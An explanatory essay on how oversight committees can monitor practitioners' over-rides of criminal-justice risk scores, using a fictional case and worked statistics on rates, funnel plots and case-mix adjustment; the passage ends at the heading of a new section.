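# Monitoring downward over-rides of risk scores: what they reveal about how practitioners use a tool

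## What is a downward over-ride, and why would an oversight committee watch it?

Police forces, probation services, courts and child protection agencies use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a person is to cause or suffer harm. A tool turns recorded facts about the person, such as age and past convictions, into a score. Many tools then use fixed cut-offs to place the score in a low, medium or high risk band. The practitioner who receives the result, such as an officer, judge or caseworker, usually makes the final decision and may depart from the result. A recorded departure is an over-ride. It is downward if the practitioner treats the person as less risky than the result indicates, and upward if more risky. Studies of bail and parole call these lenient and harsh over-rides.

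Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, recommended that oversight committees monitor over-rides, especially downward ones. An oversight committee, such as a police data ethics committee, reviews how an agency uses a tool but does not decide individual cases. The pattern of over-rides is meant to give some sign of whether practitioners and the tool work together as intended. How good a sign it is depends on why practitioners over-ride individual scores.

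### One case, from record to over-ride

For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers in a mid-sized English police force and described the score they use. A statistical model estimates the risk of reoffending from the number of offences in the last two years, the time since the latest one and the average gap between them. The software multiplies that estimate by a harm score, which adds up fixed values for each crime in the person's criminal career, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary. Only convictions and cases still before the courts count.

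Suppose another force adopts a tool of this design and adds bands: low below 30, medium from 30 to 59, and high from 60. Callum, a fictional offender, has two convictions for burglary and a third charge pending, so his harm score is 3 × 40 = 120. The model estimates his risk of reoffending at 0.55, so his total is 0.55 × 120 = 66, which is in the high band. People in the high band get weekly visits from an officer and a night curfew, while those in the medium band get one visit a month.

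The sergeant handling the case reads Callum's file and then visits him. Five weeks ago he broke both legs in a motorcycle crash. All three burglaries involved climbing through an upstairs window. The police database holds nothing about injuries, so the score could not reflect this one. She moves him to the medium band, which the force records as a downward over-ride. She picks "physical incapacity" from a fixed list of reason codes, adds two lines of explanation and sets a date to look again once he can walk.

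If Callum had scored 50 and told her that he meant to hurt a former partner, she might have moved him from medium to high, which would be an upward over-ride. Both decisions are discretionary over-rides, because they rest on her judgement of the individual case. *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of Canadian corrections, calls this power the clinical override. A policy over-ride is one that a written rule permits or requires for a whole class of cases. The force might put everyone facing a stalking charge in the high band whatever the score, or lower the band of everyone who has moved into residential care. From a run of required over-rides, a committee can learn about the rule and how many such cases a team happened to receive, but next to nothing about the sergeant.

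Police may also properly weigh aims other than risk. Kent and colleagues give the example of a person's job or education, which bail conditions can disrupt. If the sergeant had dropped the curfew so that Callum could keep a night shift at a warehouse, she might still have agreed that he was high risk. Without a suitable reason code, her decision would look like a disagreement with the tool.

### Ways of being wrong

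Over-rides matter because both the tools and the people who correct them make mistakes. Suppose the force follows 100 people for two years and 20 of them reoffend. The tool had put 30 of the 100 in the high band, and of those, 12 reoffended and 18 did not. The 18 are false positives. The other 8 people who reoffended, who had been in the low or medium band, are false negatives.

A downward over-ride is correct if it takes one of the 18 false positives out of the high band, and mistaken if it takes out one of the 12 true positives, which creates a ninth false negative. The sergeant cannot know at the time which she is doing. If the person later stays out of trouble, that is only weak evidence that the practitioner saw something the tool had missed, because with these numbers someone who lowered high-band cases at random would be right 60 per cent of the time (18 out of 30).

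Researchers often measure a tool's accuracy by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended was rated riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. For example, suppose three people who reoffended scored 70, 55 and 40, and two who did not scored 50 and 20. There are six ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The reoffender has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 40 against 50), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

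The same calculation can show whether an over-ride improves the ranking. If a practitioner lowers the non-reoffender's score from 50 to 30, all six pairs are in the right order and the AUC rises to 1. If she instead lowers the reoffender's score from 55 to 45, only four pairs are in the right order and the AUC falls to 0.67. But the AUC doesn't take into account where an agency sets the cut-offs between its risk bands, or which kind of mistake does more harm.

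That last point is a value judgement, and some developers build it into the tool. Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge did so with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the force used between 2018 and 2021. They called false positives "cautious errors" and false negatives "dangerous errors", and accepted more cautious errors to have fewer dangerous ones. A tool with that balance will put many people in its high band who would have done no harm, so practitioners should meet more cases in which lowering the band is right. But each time they lower one, they also undo a little of the caution the designers chose. A committee needs to know which kind of error its tool was designed to reduce before it interprets the over-rides.

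### Where the recommendation came from

Kent and colleagues drew on a working group at the Ethox Centre, an ethics research centre at the University of Oxford. Its members came from philosophy, statistics, law, psychology, psychiatry, criminology and the police. After early conversations produced eight provisional themes, thirteen members met for a workshop in November 2024, and five more contributed through individual discussions and written comments. The lead author used the recording to revise the themes and circulated drafts. The group ended with ten "key ethical challenges", including the relationship between tool and practitioner. The recommendation to watch over-rides is the considered opinion of a panel that was looking for consensus, and the group did not run a trial to see whether doing so improves decisions.

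The group worked from four tools in which its members had no stake. The first two, HART and COMPAS, rely on machine learning. COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts and corrections agencies in the United States use. It gives a score from 1 to 10, with 8 and above counting as high, and its owner keeps the source code secret. The third, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), serves prisons and probation in England and Wales and uses a simpler statistical formula. Practitioners combine its scores with their own judgement to assign a rating.

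The Active Risk Management System (ARMS), which all 43 police forces in England and Wales use for registered sex offenders, differs from the other tools because the officer's judgement is part of the rating. Officers assess six risk factors and five protective ones, then combine them with a score from a separate statistical tool to set a high, medium or low priority for police work. HART and COMPAS produce a band before the practitioner does anything, so a departure from it is easy to see. An ARMS officer who thinks a man is less dangerous than he looks on paper can assess the factors that way, so there may be no over-ride to count.

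The group saw two dangers. The first is that practitioners treat the tool's output as objective and stop questioning it. They may even feel unable to depart from it when they know something important, for example that a gang is actively targeting the person in front of them. The second is that practitioners over-ride too readily or without adequate reasons, and so bring back the inconsistency and bias that the tool was meant to reduce. A force that restricts over-rides to reduce the second danger will tend to make the first one worse, which is presumably why the group asked committees to monitor over-riding rather than asking forces to ban it.

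### Should anyone adjust a validated score?

Some scholars would nearly ban over-rides. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that adjusting the result of a well-validated tool defeats the point of having one. In his book *Just Algorithms*, according to a review of the same name (Huq, 2021), he wants agencies to give decision-makers no option to second-guess the result. His position in *Preventive Justice* (Slobogin, 2021) is a little softer. There he would presume that the result settles the question of risk, and departures should be rare and rest on unique circumstances or obvious anomalies, such as a person with a high score for violence who has since become disabled, or a person with a low score who makes a genuine threat. Callum's broken legs would probably qualify as an exception.

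One reason for this presumption is a 2006 analysis, cited by Slobogin, that pooled 41 studies and found statistical methods clearly better than clinical judgement at predicting violence and crime. Several studies of over-rides, including one by Guay and Parent that Kent and colleagues also cite, suggest that over-rides reduce accuracy.

Practitioners very often base their adjustments on something the tool has already counted. For example, a judge sees a low score, notices two prior offences and decides that the person must be riskier than that, although the score already includes those offences. This double counting also happens with downward adjustments. If the sergeant had lowered Callum's band because he "only" commits burglary, she would have counted that fact twice, because the score already reflects it by giving burglary 40 points rather than 100. Lowering his band because "he has been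 quiet for months" would also be double counting, since the model includes the time since the last offence.

Slobogin extends the point to factors that developers tested and rejected. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a well-known violence tool, uses twelve of the roughly fifty factors its developers examined. If a factor was rejected because it had no connection with later violence, a practitioner who relies on it is adding noise. Developers also drop factors because the data are hard to get, and Slobogin accepts those factors as fair grounds for an adjustment.

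Fazel, a psychiatrist and a co-author of the 2026 article, helped to develop OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of violent reoffending after release from prison. Even so, Fazel has argued in earlier work with other colleagues that tools should assist professional judgement, because they miss facts about the individual. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, which tested OxRec on 1,770 people, reports good predictive performance but proposes the tool only as a supplement to professional judgement.

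In practice the two camps differ less than they seem to. Kent and colleagues want every tool to allow over-rides, but only for specific circumstances that the tool does not capture, and with a written justification. They also want practitioners to see which factors the tool includes, so that they don't count a factor twice. Practitioners cannot check how much weight a secret formula, such as that of COMPAS, has already given a fact. Slobogin would allow much the same exceptions. The two camps still disagree about how often real exceptions occur and whether practitioners can tell them from hunches. Both are questions of fact, and a force's own over-ride records provide evidence on them.

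### Why downward?

Kent and colleagues do not explain why committees should look at downward over-rides in particular, but an obvious reason is that a mistaken one can leave a dangerous person without supervision or a victim without protection. Their discussion of DASH, a checklist that British police use in domestic abuse cases, shows how much a victim's protection can depend on the risk grading. A high-risk grading brings a referral to a conference at which several agencies plan the victim's protection, while victims graded medium or standard typically get little or no specialist follow-up. An officer who moves a case from high to medium may therefore remove nearly all the help the victim would have received.

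Downward over-rides also deserve attention because they go against the practitioner's own interest. People are much more likely to hear that a released person committed a serious crime than to find out that a harmless person was detained needlessly. The officers Marciniak interviewed feared blame if they had not used the score and something then went wrong. A practitioner who lowers a band despite that fear may have a very good reason, or may have too many high-risk cases and too little time.

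A committee that watches only downward over-rides will miss the harm done by upward ones. A mistaken upward over-ride imposes the curfew, lost job or weeks in custody that a correct downward one spares someone. Slobogin is particularly concerned about upward over-rides because they are more common and tend to make predictions worse. One of the studies Slobogin cites, a Human Rights Watch report on bail in California, found that judges over-rode 16 per cent of a tool's recommendations to detain and 53 per cent of its recommendations to release. A committee that counted only downward over-rides would have missed the second group, in which judges were harsher than the tool advised.

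The recommendation does not make clear whether committees should monitor only downward over-rides or upward ones too. In one place Kent and colleagues ask committees to monitor the "frequency and direction of downward over-rides", which is slightly muddled, since a downward over-ride has only one direction. Elsewhere they ask for over-ride rates "and their direction", which would include both kinds. They do not specify how to calculate a rate, what to compare it with or what level should cause alarm. If a committee learned that its officers had lowered 12 per cent of high-risk cases last year, it could not tell from the article whether that was too many, too few or about right.

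## Which measures should a committee compute, and when is a figure unusual?

To judge whether an over-ride rate of 12 per cent is high, a committee needs to know what it is a percentage of and how much chance alone could have changed it. Most of the calculations the committee needs already exist. Youth detention centres in the United States have counted over-rides for at least twenty years, and hospital regulators have had to work out when one hospital's death rate differs enough from the others to justify an investigation.

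### A year of over-rides

Suppose the force that assessed Callum makes 2,000 assessments in a year. The tool puts 300 people in the high band, 700 in the medium band and 1,000 in the low band. Officers lower 45 of the high cases and 15 of the medium ones, and they raise 90 others. No written rule fixes anyone's band, so all 150 over-rides are discretionary. A committee could compute the following measures from the force's records, though some need additional made-up figures for this example.

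| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downward over-ride rate | downward over-rides ÷ cases in the high or medium band | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |
| Upward over-ride rate | upward over-rides ÷ cases in the low or medium band | 90 ÷ 1,700 = 5.3% |
| Ratio of the two | downward rate ÷ upward rate | 6 ÷ 5.3 = 1.1 |
| Bands moved | total bands moved down ÷ downward over-rides | 65 ÷ 60 = 1.08 |
| Specific reasons | downward over-rides with a specific reason code ÷ all downward over-rides | 42 ÷ 60 = 70% |
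| Supervisor approval | downward over-rides a supervisor approved ÷ all downward over-rides | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% |
| Outcome | people lowered from high to medium who reoffended within a year ÷ all people lowered from high to medium | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% |

A simpler measure is the share of all assessments that ended in a downward over-ride, which was 3 per cent (60 out of 2,000). It is a poor guide to how officers behave, because half of those 2,000 people were already in the lowest band and nobody could have lowered them. If the force assessed an extra 1,000 low-band people next year and officers behaved as before, the figure would drop to 2 per cent. It mainly helps a manager estimate how much of the force's workload involves an over-ride.

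The committee should divide the number of lowered cases by the number of eligible cases to find out how often officers lower a band when they can. This gives a combined rate of 6 per cent, but officers lowered 15 per cent of high-band cases (45 out of 300) and only 2 per cent of medium-band cases (15 out of 700). If next year's intake were 500 high and 500 medium, the combined rate would rise to 8.6 per cent even if officers treated each band as they do now. The committee should therefore look at each band separately. It will probably care most about the high-band rate, because people lowered from that band lost the weekly visits and the curfew.

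The choice of denominator can change real figures even more. A guide to detention tools from the Annie E. Casey Foundation (2006), a charity that helps American counties reduce youth detention, includes a trial in Clark County, Nevada. Staff there screened 307 young people and detained 73 whom the tool would have released or sent to a programme outside custody. That is 24 per cent of everyone screened, but 64 per cent of the 115 who were eligible for an upward over-ride. Staff released only 3 of the 192 young people whom the tool marked for detention, a downward over-ride rate of 2 per cent. The 192 includes some young people whom staff had no power to release before a court hearing, so it is slightly too large a denominator.

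Sedgwick County's *2021 KDAI Override Report*, from a youth intake centre in Kansas, gives two over-ride rates. Staff over-rode the tool in 70 of 830 assessments, or 8 per cent. Excluding the 207 cases in which detention was mandatory raises the rate to 11 per cent. All 70 over-rides were upward, and the remaining 623 cases include young people whose scores already called for detention and so could not be over-ridden upward. The rate among eligible cases must therefore have been higher than 11 per cent. In 60 of the 70 cases, the recorded reason was a firearm. When one reason accounts for so many over-rides, a committee should ask whether staff are following a rule, written or unwritten. If they are, those cases should be counted separately as policy over-rides.

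### Up against down

Going by raw counts, the invented force looks harsh, because its officers raised 90 people and lowered 60. Going by rates it looks very slightly lenient, at 6 per cent against 5.3 per cent. The rates make the fairer comparison, since 1,700 people could have gone up and only 1,000 could have gone down. (The 700 medium cases count in both denominators because they could have moved either way.)

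The ratio helps identify a team that leans in one direction, but it should always be reported with the two rates used to calculate it. A team that lowers 0.6 per cent of eligible cases and raises 0.53 per cent has the same ratio as this force but over-rides scores a tenth as often. The ratio can also rise because officers are raising fewer people rather than lowering more, and it is undefined for an officer who raised nobody.

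Some reports also give the share of people in a final category who got there by over-ride. The advocacy group Voices for Children reported that 578 of the 1,191 young people detained in Nebraska between September 2013 and August 2014, or nearly half, had scored low enough for release. This figure helps show who is in detention, but it is not an over-ride rate, because the denominator leaves out everyone whom officers released as the tool advised. In the invented force, if 40 of the 750 people who end up in the medium band, and so receive monthly visits, had originally scored high, the equivalent share would be about 5 per cent. That would matter to whoever plans the visits.

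### What a rate leaves out

Suppose that 40 of the 45 people lowered from the high band went to medium and 5 went to low. Including the 15 people lowered from medium to low, the 60 over-rides moved people down a total of 65 bands, an average of 1.08 each. That average is nearly useless here, and a committee would do better to count the two-band drops and read all five files.

The committee should also look at how far above the cut-off the lowered cases were. Callum scored 66 when the high band began at 60. Kent and colleagues point out that cut-offs are arbitrary and that it makes little sense to treat a person who scores 29 very differently from one who scores 30. An officer who mostly lowers people in the low 60s may only be allowing for this arbitrariness, while one who lowers people scoring 110 disagrees with the tool much more. Both officers could have the same over-ride rate and move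 people the same number of bands.

The share of over-rides with a specific reason code depends heavily on how well the list of codes is written. The Annie E. Casey Foundation advises against codes such as "danger to others" and suggests "threatens to harm others if released", which a supervisor can check. It also recommends separate codes for being unable to find the parent, the parent being unable to come at once and the parent refusing to take the child, because each has a different remedy. According to Voices for Children, officers in Nebraska chose "other" for 65.8 per cent of their over-rides to detention. In Sedgwick County the share coded as "other circumstances" was 3 per cent. The Nebraska officers who chose "other" most often noted a worry that the child might run away. Detention tools normally score the risk of missing court already, so some of these officers may have been counting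 it twice, but a committee cannot tell from a code of "other".

In the invented force, 42 of the 60 downward over-rides have a specific code, 12 are coded "other" and 6 have no reason recorded. The committee should report the last two groups separately. A large "other" group may mean the list lacks a reason officers often need. A blank means someone didn't fill in the form, or the software let them skip it.

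Supervisors approved 54 of the 60 over-rides. The other 6 are clear breaches if the force requires approval. The 54 are harder to interpret, because a supervisor who reads every file could approve the same number as one who signs everything. Refusals help to distinguish the two. If supervisors also turned down 11 requests, they approved 54 of 65, or 83 per cent, and the committee knows that at least some of them refuse requests. The force has to log refused requests separately, because they never become over-rides.

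The committee would most like to know about outcomes, but outcome figures are the easiest ones here to misread. Suppose that 8 of the 40 people lowered from high to medium (20 per cent) reoffended within a year, compared with 35 per cent of those who stayed in the high band and 15 per cent of those whom the tool had put in the medium band. These figures do not establish that officers picked out the safer high-band cases. With only 40 people, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 35 per cent. The groups also had different levels of supervision, and an agency often sees the result of its decision for only some of the people it decides about.

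### Over-rides that never reach the count

Some tools let practitioners add or subtract points before the total is final. The Annie E. Casey Foundation treats these adjustments as part of the score, and an over-ride as something that happens afterwards. In a trial in Santa Clara County, California, staff used such points on 132 of 293 forms. The points changed the recommendation to detention for 3 young people and to release for 8. None of these 11 cases would appear in a count of over-rides, although a practitioner's judgement changed the recommendation in each. A committee whose tool works like this should count the cases in which discretionary points move someone across a cut-off, and report them alongside the over-rides.

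A practitioner can also leave the band unchanged and ignore it. If the sergeant had kept Callum in the high band but visited him only once a month, she would have over-ridden the tool in practice, but the over-ride figures would not show it. Detention centres can miss over-rides too, because some don't count a young person as detained during a grace period of several hours. The longer that period is, the more young people staff can lock up against the tool's advice without recording an over-ride. The Foundation therefore tells counties to define when detention begins before they start counting. A police force could similarly check its visit logs against its risk bands to find unrecorded over-rides.

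### Splitting the figures

The whole-force rate can hide the fact that one team lowers nearly every score and another lowers none, so the committee will want to split it by officer, team, demographic group, type of case and month. Each part needs its own denominator. Sedgwick County breaks its 70 over-rides down by gender, ethnicity and race, and 49 of them concerned Black young people. It does not list how many Black young people staff assessed, or how many were eligible. Without those numbers, 49 out of 70 could reflect how staff over-ride scores or who the police brought in.

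Every split also leaves fewer cases in each group. If the force has 30 officers, its 300 high-band cases average 10 per officer. Splitting these by month leaves an average of less than one per officer, so the monthly rates will jump between 0 and 100 per cent by chance. The Casey Foundation suggests at least 300 cases for a trial whose results will be broken down, but even then some groups can be very small. In Clark County, staff detained 75 per cent of "Asian/Other" young people against 85 per cent overall, a difference the guide attributes to there being only 16 young people in that group.

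A sensible compromise is to review the whole force every month, teams every quarter and individual officers over a year or longer. The committee should decide how to break down the figures before it sees the results, because anyone who searches through enough combinations of officer, offence and month will find one that looks alarming.

### Is 30 per cent too many?

The sergeant who lowered Callum's band handled 40 high-band cases that year and lowered the band in 12 of them (30 per cent), twice the force's rate.

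Suppose she is in fact an ordinary officer who, in the long run, lowers 15 per cent of high-band cases. Out of 40 she would lower 6 on average, but the number would vary from one batch of 40 to the next, just as ten tosses of a coin don't always give five heads. The standard error measures the usual size of that variation. With an expected rate *p* and *n* cases, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points.

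About 95 per cent of the time, an ordinary officer's rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of 15 per cent, here between 4 and 26 per cent. About 99.8 per cent of the time, it will be within 3.09 standard errors, or between zero and 32 per cent. The sergeant's 30 per cent is outside the first range but inside the second, which is a decent reason for someone to read her files but nowhere near enough for a reprimand.

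A constable who lowered 3 of 10 high-band scores also has a rate of 30 per cent, but with so few cases the standard error is 11 points and the 95 per cent limits run from zero to 37 per cent. An ordinary officer with ten cases would lower three or more about 18 per cent of the time, so the constable's rate does not show that he is unusual. A rate of zero would not show it either, because an ordinary officer has a 20 per cent chance of lowering none out of ten. An officer would need at least 23 high-band cases before having no over-rides became as surprising as a result outside the 95 per cent limits.

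The formula is an approximation and becomes less accurate as the numbers get smaller. Because over-rides come in whole numbers, an analyst cannot set the exact chance that an ordinary unit will fall outside a limit, as Manktelow and Seaton explain in *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (2012). For example, an ordinary officer with 40 cases will lower 11 or more of them 3.0 per cent of the time and 12 or more 1.2 per cent of the time, so no whole number gives the intended 2.5 per cent. For officers with few cases, an analyst should use the exact binomial probability instead of the formula, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

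The choice of expected rate also affects whether a figure looks unusual. The force's 15 per cent includes the sergeant's own cases, and she made 12 of the 45 over-rides. Her colleagues lowered 33 of 260, or 12.7 per cent. If the committee uses their rate instead, the upper 99.8 per cent limit falls to about 29 per cent and she is just outside it, although her decisions are the same. When a reasonable change of method moves someone across a limit, the committee should treat the case as borderline and not argue about which side of the limit the person is on.

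### One or two in every thirty

By design, 5 per cent of ordinary officers fall outside the 95 per cent limits. If a committee tests 30 ordinary officers once a year, an average of 1.5 will fall outside the limits, and there is a 79 per cent chance of at least one. A committee that investigates everybody outside those limits will therefore investigate an innocent officer in most years. Monthly testing would produce an average of 18 false alarms a year with the 95 per cent limits, and fewer than one with the 99.8 per cent limits.

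In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) compared the change in rates of MRSA, an infection that resists antibiotics, across 168 hospital trusts in England. Sixteen trusts were outside the 95 per cent limits, where chance alone would have put 8.4, so roughly half of the sixteen might have been ordinary, and the plot could not show which. Three were outside the 99.8 per cent limits, where chance would have put about 0.3. They also criticise an American rating company that used 90 per cent limits and gave its worst grade to 10 to 15 per cent of hospitals and its best grade to another 10 to 15 per cent. Chance puts 5 per cent of ordinary hospitals at each end, so between a third and a half of the hospitals singled out probably got their grades by luck.

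A committee can adjust its limits to control the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged officers who are false alarms. For a force of 30 officers, it is simpler to use both sets of limits. The committee can discreetly check the files of anyone outside the inner limits and fully review anyone outside the outer limits.

The same reasoning applies to monthly rates. In Sedgwick County in 2021, the over-ride rate, excluding mandatory cases, was 8 per cent in January and 18 per cent in July. July's rate was not unusual, although it would stand out on a chart. It came from 9 over-rides in 50 cases, and with an annual rate of 11 per cent, the 95 per cent limits for 50 cases are about 2 to 20 per cent. The other eleven months were also within their limits.

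### Funnel plots

The statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended a graph that makes these comparisons at a glance, in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004). For over-rides, each officer would be a dot. The horizontal axis would show the number of eligible cases and the vertical axis the over-ride rate. A flat line marks the expected rate, and the limits are curves on either side of it at

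expected rate ± *k* × standard error,

where *k* is about 2 for the 95 per cent limits and about 3 for the 99.8 per cent limits. Because the standard error shrinks as the cases increase, the curves start far apart on the left and close in towards the right, like a funnel on its side. With an expected rate of 15 per cent, three officers who each lowered 30 per cent of their cases would be in very different positions.

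| High-band cases | Lowered | 95% limits | 99.8% limits | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0–37% | 0–50% | inside both |
| 40 | 12 | 4–26% | 0–32% | between the two |
| 100 | 30 | 8–22% | 4–26% | outside both |

A league table, the obvious alternative, would rank all three equal. It would also tend to put people with few cases at the top and bottom, because small samples give the most extreme rates. If 30 ordinary officers each had 10 high-band cases, there would be about a 79 per cent chance that the officer at the top had lowered 40 per cent or more of them.

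A committee can easily take the lines on a funnel plot too seriously. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe how, under the star ratings that English regulators used to give hospitals, Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge dropped from three stars to two in 2004–05 because four too few of its 417 junior doctors had signed up to a deal on working hours. The fixed ceilings that some agencies set for over-rides can also make small differences matter too much. A funnel plot takes the number of cases into account, but an officer just inside a curve is still practically the same as one just outside it.

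### Allowing for case mix

The sergeant had 40 high-band cases when the average officer had 10, which suggests that her work is unusual in other ways as well. Suppose she is the force's link with the local hospitals. The tool knows nothing about health, so officers often have good reason to lower people who are seriously ill or injured. Across the force, 50 of the 300 high-band cases involve such a person, and officers lower 40 per cent of them. They lower 10 per cent of the other 250. (That makes 20 and 25 over-rides, which add up to the force's 45.)

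Half of the sergeant's 40 cases came from the hospitals. To adjust for case mix, an analyst multiplies her number of cases of each type by the force's rate for that type and adds up the results:

expected over-rides = (20 × 0.40) + (20 × 0.10) = 8 + 2 = 10.

She lowered 12 scores. Her ratio of observed to expected over-rides is 1.2, and an ordinary officer with her cases would lower between 5 and 15 about 95 per cent of the time. Her unadjusted rate was twice the force's average and outside the 95 per cent limits, but it is unremarkable once her cases are taken into account. For a graph, the analyst can multiply 1.2 by the force's average of 15 per cent and plot her at 18 per cent.

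With more than two or three types of case, it is easier to use a regression model to estimate each case's probability of an over-ride from the offence, the score, the person's age and so on. An officer's expected number of over-rides is the sum of the probabilities for her cases. Hospitals have done this with deaths for decades, and *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to free software, explains how to plot the ratios of observed to expected deaths. It starts from the point that ranking hospitals on raw death rates is unfair, because a hospital with many elderly patients will probably have more deaths than one with younger patients.

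The expected number reflects what officers in this force usually do with such cases, which may be wrong. If every officer is too quick to lower people with a broken leg, the sergeant's ratio will still be close to 1. An analyst who adjusts for the reason codes that officers chose will explain away nearly everything, because an officer who writes "physical incapacity" on every file will seem to have many incapacitated people. It is safer to adjust for facts that were recorded before the decision and that the officer did not control. However, if the committee is checking whether officers treat two ethnic groups differently, including ethnicity in the model will remove the difference the committee is looking for.

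### When nearly everyone is unusual

All the limits so far are based on the assumption that ordinary officers share one underlying rate and differ only by chance. This is rather implausible for over-rides, because some officers are more cautious than others and some have a supervisor who dislikes paperwork. If these differences are large, a funnel plot that allows only for chance will put many officers outside the limits, and being outside them will no longer show that an officer is unusual.

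Statisticians call this over-dispersion. Spiegelhalter and colleagues list several causes, most of which fit over-rides well. One is poor case-mix adjustment. Another is very large samples, which make trivial differences statistically significant. Over-dispersion is also typical of things an organisation decides for itself, such as over-rides, rather than events subject to chance. The remaining cause, and the one the regulator set out to find, is that some units really are performing much better or worse than others.

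Their usual remedy is to accept a certain spread between units as normal and widen the limits to match. Leave case mix aside for a moment, and suppose that officers' long-run rates spread around 15 per cent with a standard deviation of 6 points. The analyst combines this with the sergeant's standard error:

√(5.6² + 6²) = 8.2 points.

The 95 per cent limits for 40 cases now run from zero to 31 per cent, and the sergeant is inside them. The analyst has to estimate the spread from the force's own data, so a few extreme officers could inflate the estimate and widen the limits enough to fall inside them. To prevent that, the analyst moves the most extreme values, for example the top and bottom tenth, closer to the rest before measuring the spread.

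The method used to widen the limits can affect who is flagged. Spiegelhalter and colleagues looked at deaths after emergency admission in the third quarter of 2006 and tried two adjustments. One multiplied all the limits by the same factor, and the other added a fixed spread between hospitals, as in the sergeant's case. Only the second left Mid Staffordshire, a trust later subject to a public inquiry into appalling care, outside the upper 99.8 per cent limit.

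A multilevel model uses the same two quantities to estimate each officer's long-run rate. It treats officers as members of a group and pulls each one's observed rate towards the group's average, and the fewer cases an officer has, the harder it pulls. In the simplest version, the weight on the officer's own record is

spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²).

The sergeant's weight is 36 ÷ (36 + 32), or 0.53, so her estimated long-run rate is 23 per cent, a little over halfway from 15 to 30 per cent. The constable who lowered 3 of 10 has a weight of only 0.22 and an estimated rate of 18 per cent. For an officer who lowered 30 of 100, the estimate would be 26 per cent.

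These estimates are also the best guess for next year. Suppose the committee writes the sergeant a stern letter and her rate drops from 30 to 23 per cent. The drop is not evidence that the letter worked, because part of her high figure was luck and the model's estimate for her was already 23 per cent. Unusually low figures also tend to rise again. The government set targets for reducing MRSA by using a single year, 2003–04, as the baseline. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust happened to have only 23 cases that year, after 37 the year before. It then had 40, 41 and 38, and missed its target three years running. A force that wants to know what is normal for a team should average several years.

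### Small differences that last

Limits wide enough to avoid flagging ordinary officers will also miss some who are consistently different. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, using 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over eleven years. Only 4 of the 877 annual results, one for each unit in each year, were above the upper 99.8 per cent limit, so a registry that looked at one year at a time would have found little to worry about.

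But when they kept only the results inside the narrower 95 per cent limits, units still differed by more than chance could explain. For two similar patients in two units picked at random, the odds of dying were typically about 13 per cent higher in the worse unit. Some units stayed in the upper part of the funnel year after year without ever crossing the outer line. Termorshuizen and colleagues recommend reading funnel plots together with multilevel models and trends over several years. They add that a high death rate over several years doesn't necessarily mean bad care, because the adjustment for case mix is imperfect, and that someone has to investigate the unit itself.

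A running total is the easiest way to catch a small but lasting difference in over-rides. Each month the analyst adds up the over-rides a team has made so far and subtracts the number expected. If a team is expected to lower one case a month but lowers two, no single month's figure looks unusual, because a team with an average of one will lower two or more in about a quarter of all months. After a year, though, the team has lowered 24 cases when the expected number was 12, and the probability of a total that high arising by chance is about one in 700.

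None of these methods can establish whether the over-rides were right, so someone eventually has to read the files. A committee that reads only the sergeant's files will not learn whether they are worse than anyone else's. It could copy English health regulators, who inspected the 10 per cent of hospitals that looked worst on the data and a random sample of the rest. In 2006 inspectors found that hospitals had wrongly declared that they met a standard in 26 per cent of checks in the first group and 13 per cent in the random group. So the data did help to find problems, but most checks in the first group found nothing wrong, and the random group had many problems that the data had missed.

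### The records all this depends on

The force has to store a few facts about every assessment, including those nobody over-rode, because they are needed for the denominators. Callum's record might look like this.

| Field | Callum's entry | Why the committee needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Original score and band | 66, high | to know that an over-ride happened and how far above the cut-off he was |
| Final band | medium | to get the direction and the number of bands moved |
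| Reason | "physical incapacity", with two lines of explanation | to separate new information from double counting |
| Who decided | the sergeant | to split the figures by officer and team |
| Who approved | her inspector | to check that somebody reviewed the decision |
| Date | 14 March, with a review due in June | to follow trends and see whether the review took place |
| Outcome | any new offence within a year | to compare him with people whose band stayed the same |

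Storing the tool's version and the cut-offs in force on the day is also worthwhile, because otherwise a change in the software could look like a change in the officers' behaviour.

The Maryland Department of Juvenile Services' *Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (DRAI)* ends with separate lines for the risk score, the risk level, the recommendation and the decision staff made. Anyone with a set of completed forms can count the over-rides by comparing the last two lines. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide for American agencies, recommends that they document every over-ride with the operator's reasons and regularly publish reports on how often operators over-ride and why. For systems that influence decisions such as arrest, bail or sentencing, it also recommends complete audit trails that lawyers can consult in an appeal.

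If the force's database had only one field for the risk band, an officer who changed the band would erase the tool's original rating. If 30 of the year's 90 upward over-rides moved people from medium to high, 55 from low to medium and 5 from low to high, the committee would find 290 people in the high band, 750 in medium and 960 in low at the end of the year. Even if someone remembered that the tool had produced 300, 700 and 1,000, the high band would seem to have lost only 10 people, when in fact 45 left it and 35 others came in. The committee could not calculate any of the measures in this section. Researchers who later used the database to test how well the tool predicts reoffending would be testing a mixture of the tool's ratings and the officers' without knowing it.

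Running the tool again will not recover the lost scores. Callum's score depends on his offences in the last two years and the time since the latest one, and both will have changed by the time the committee asks.

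## How often do corrections staff over-ride, and does it make ratings more accurate?

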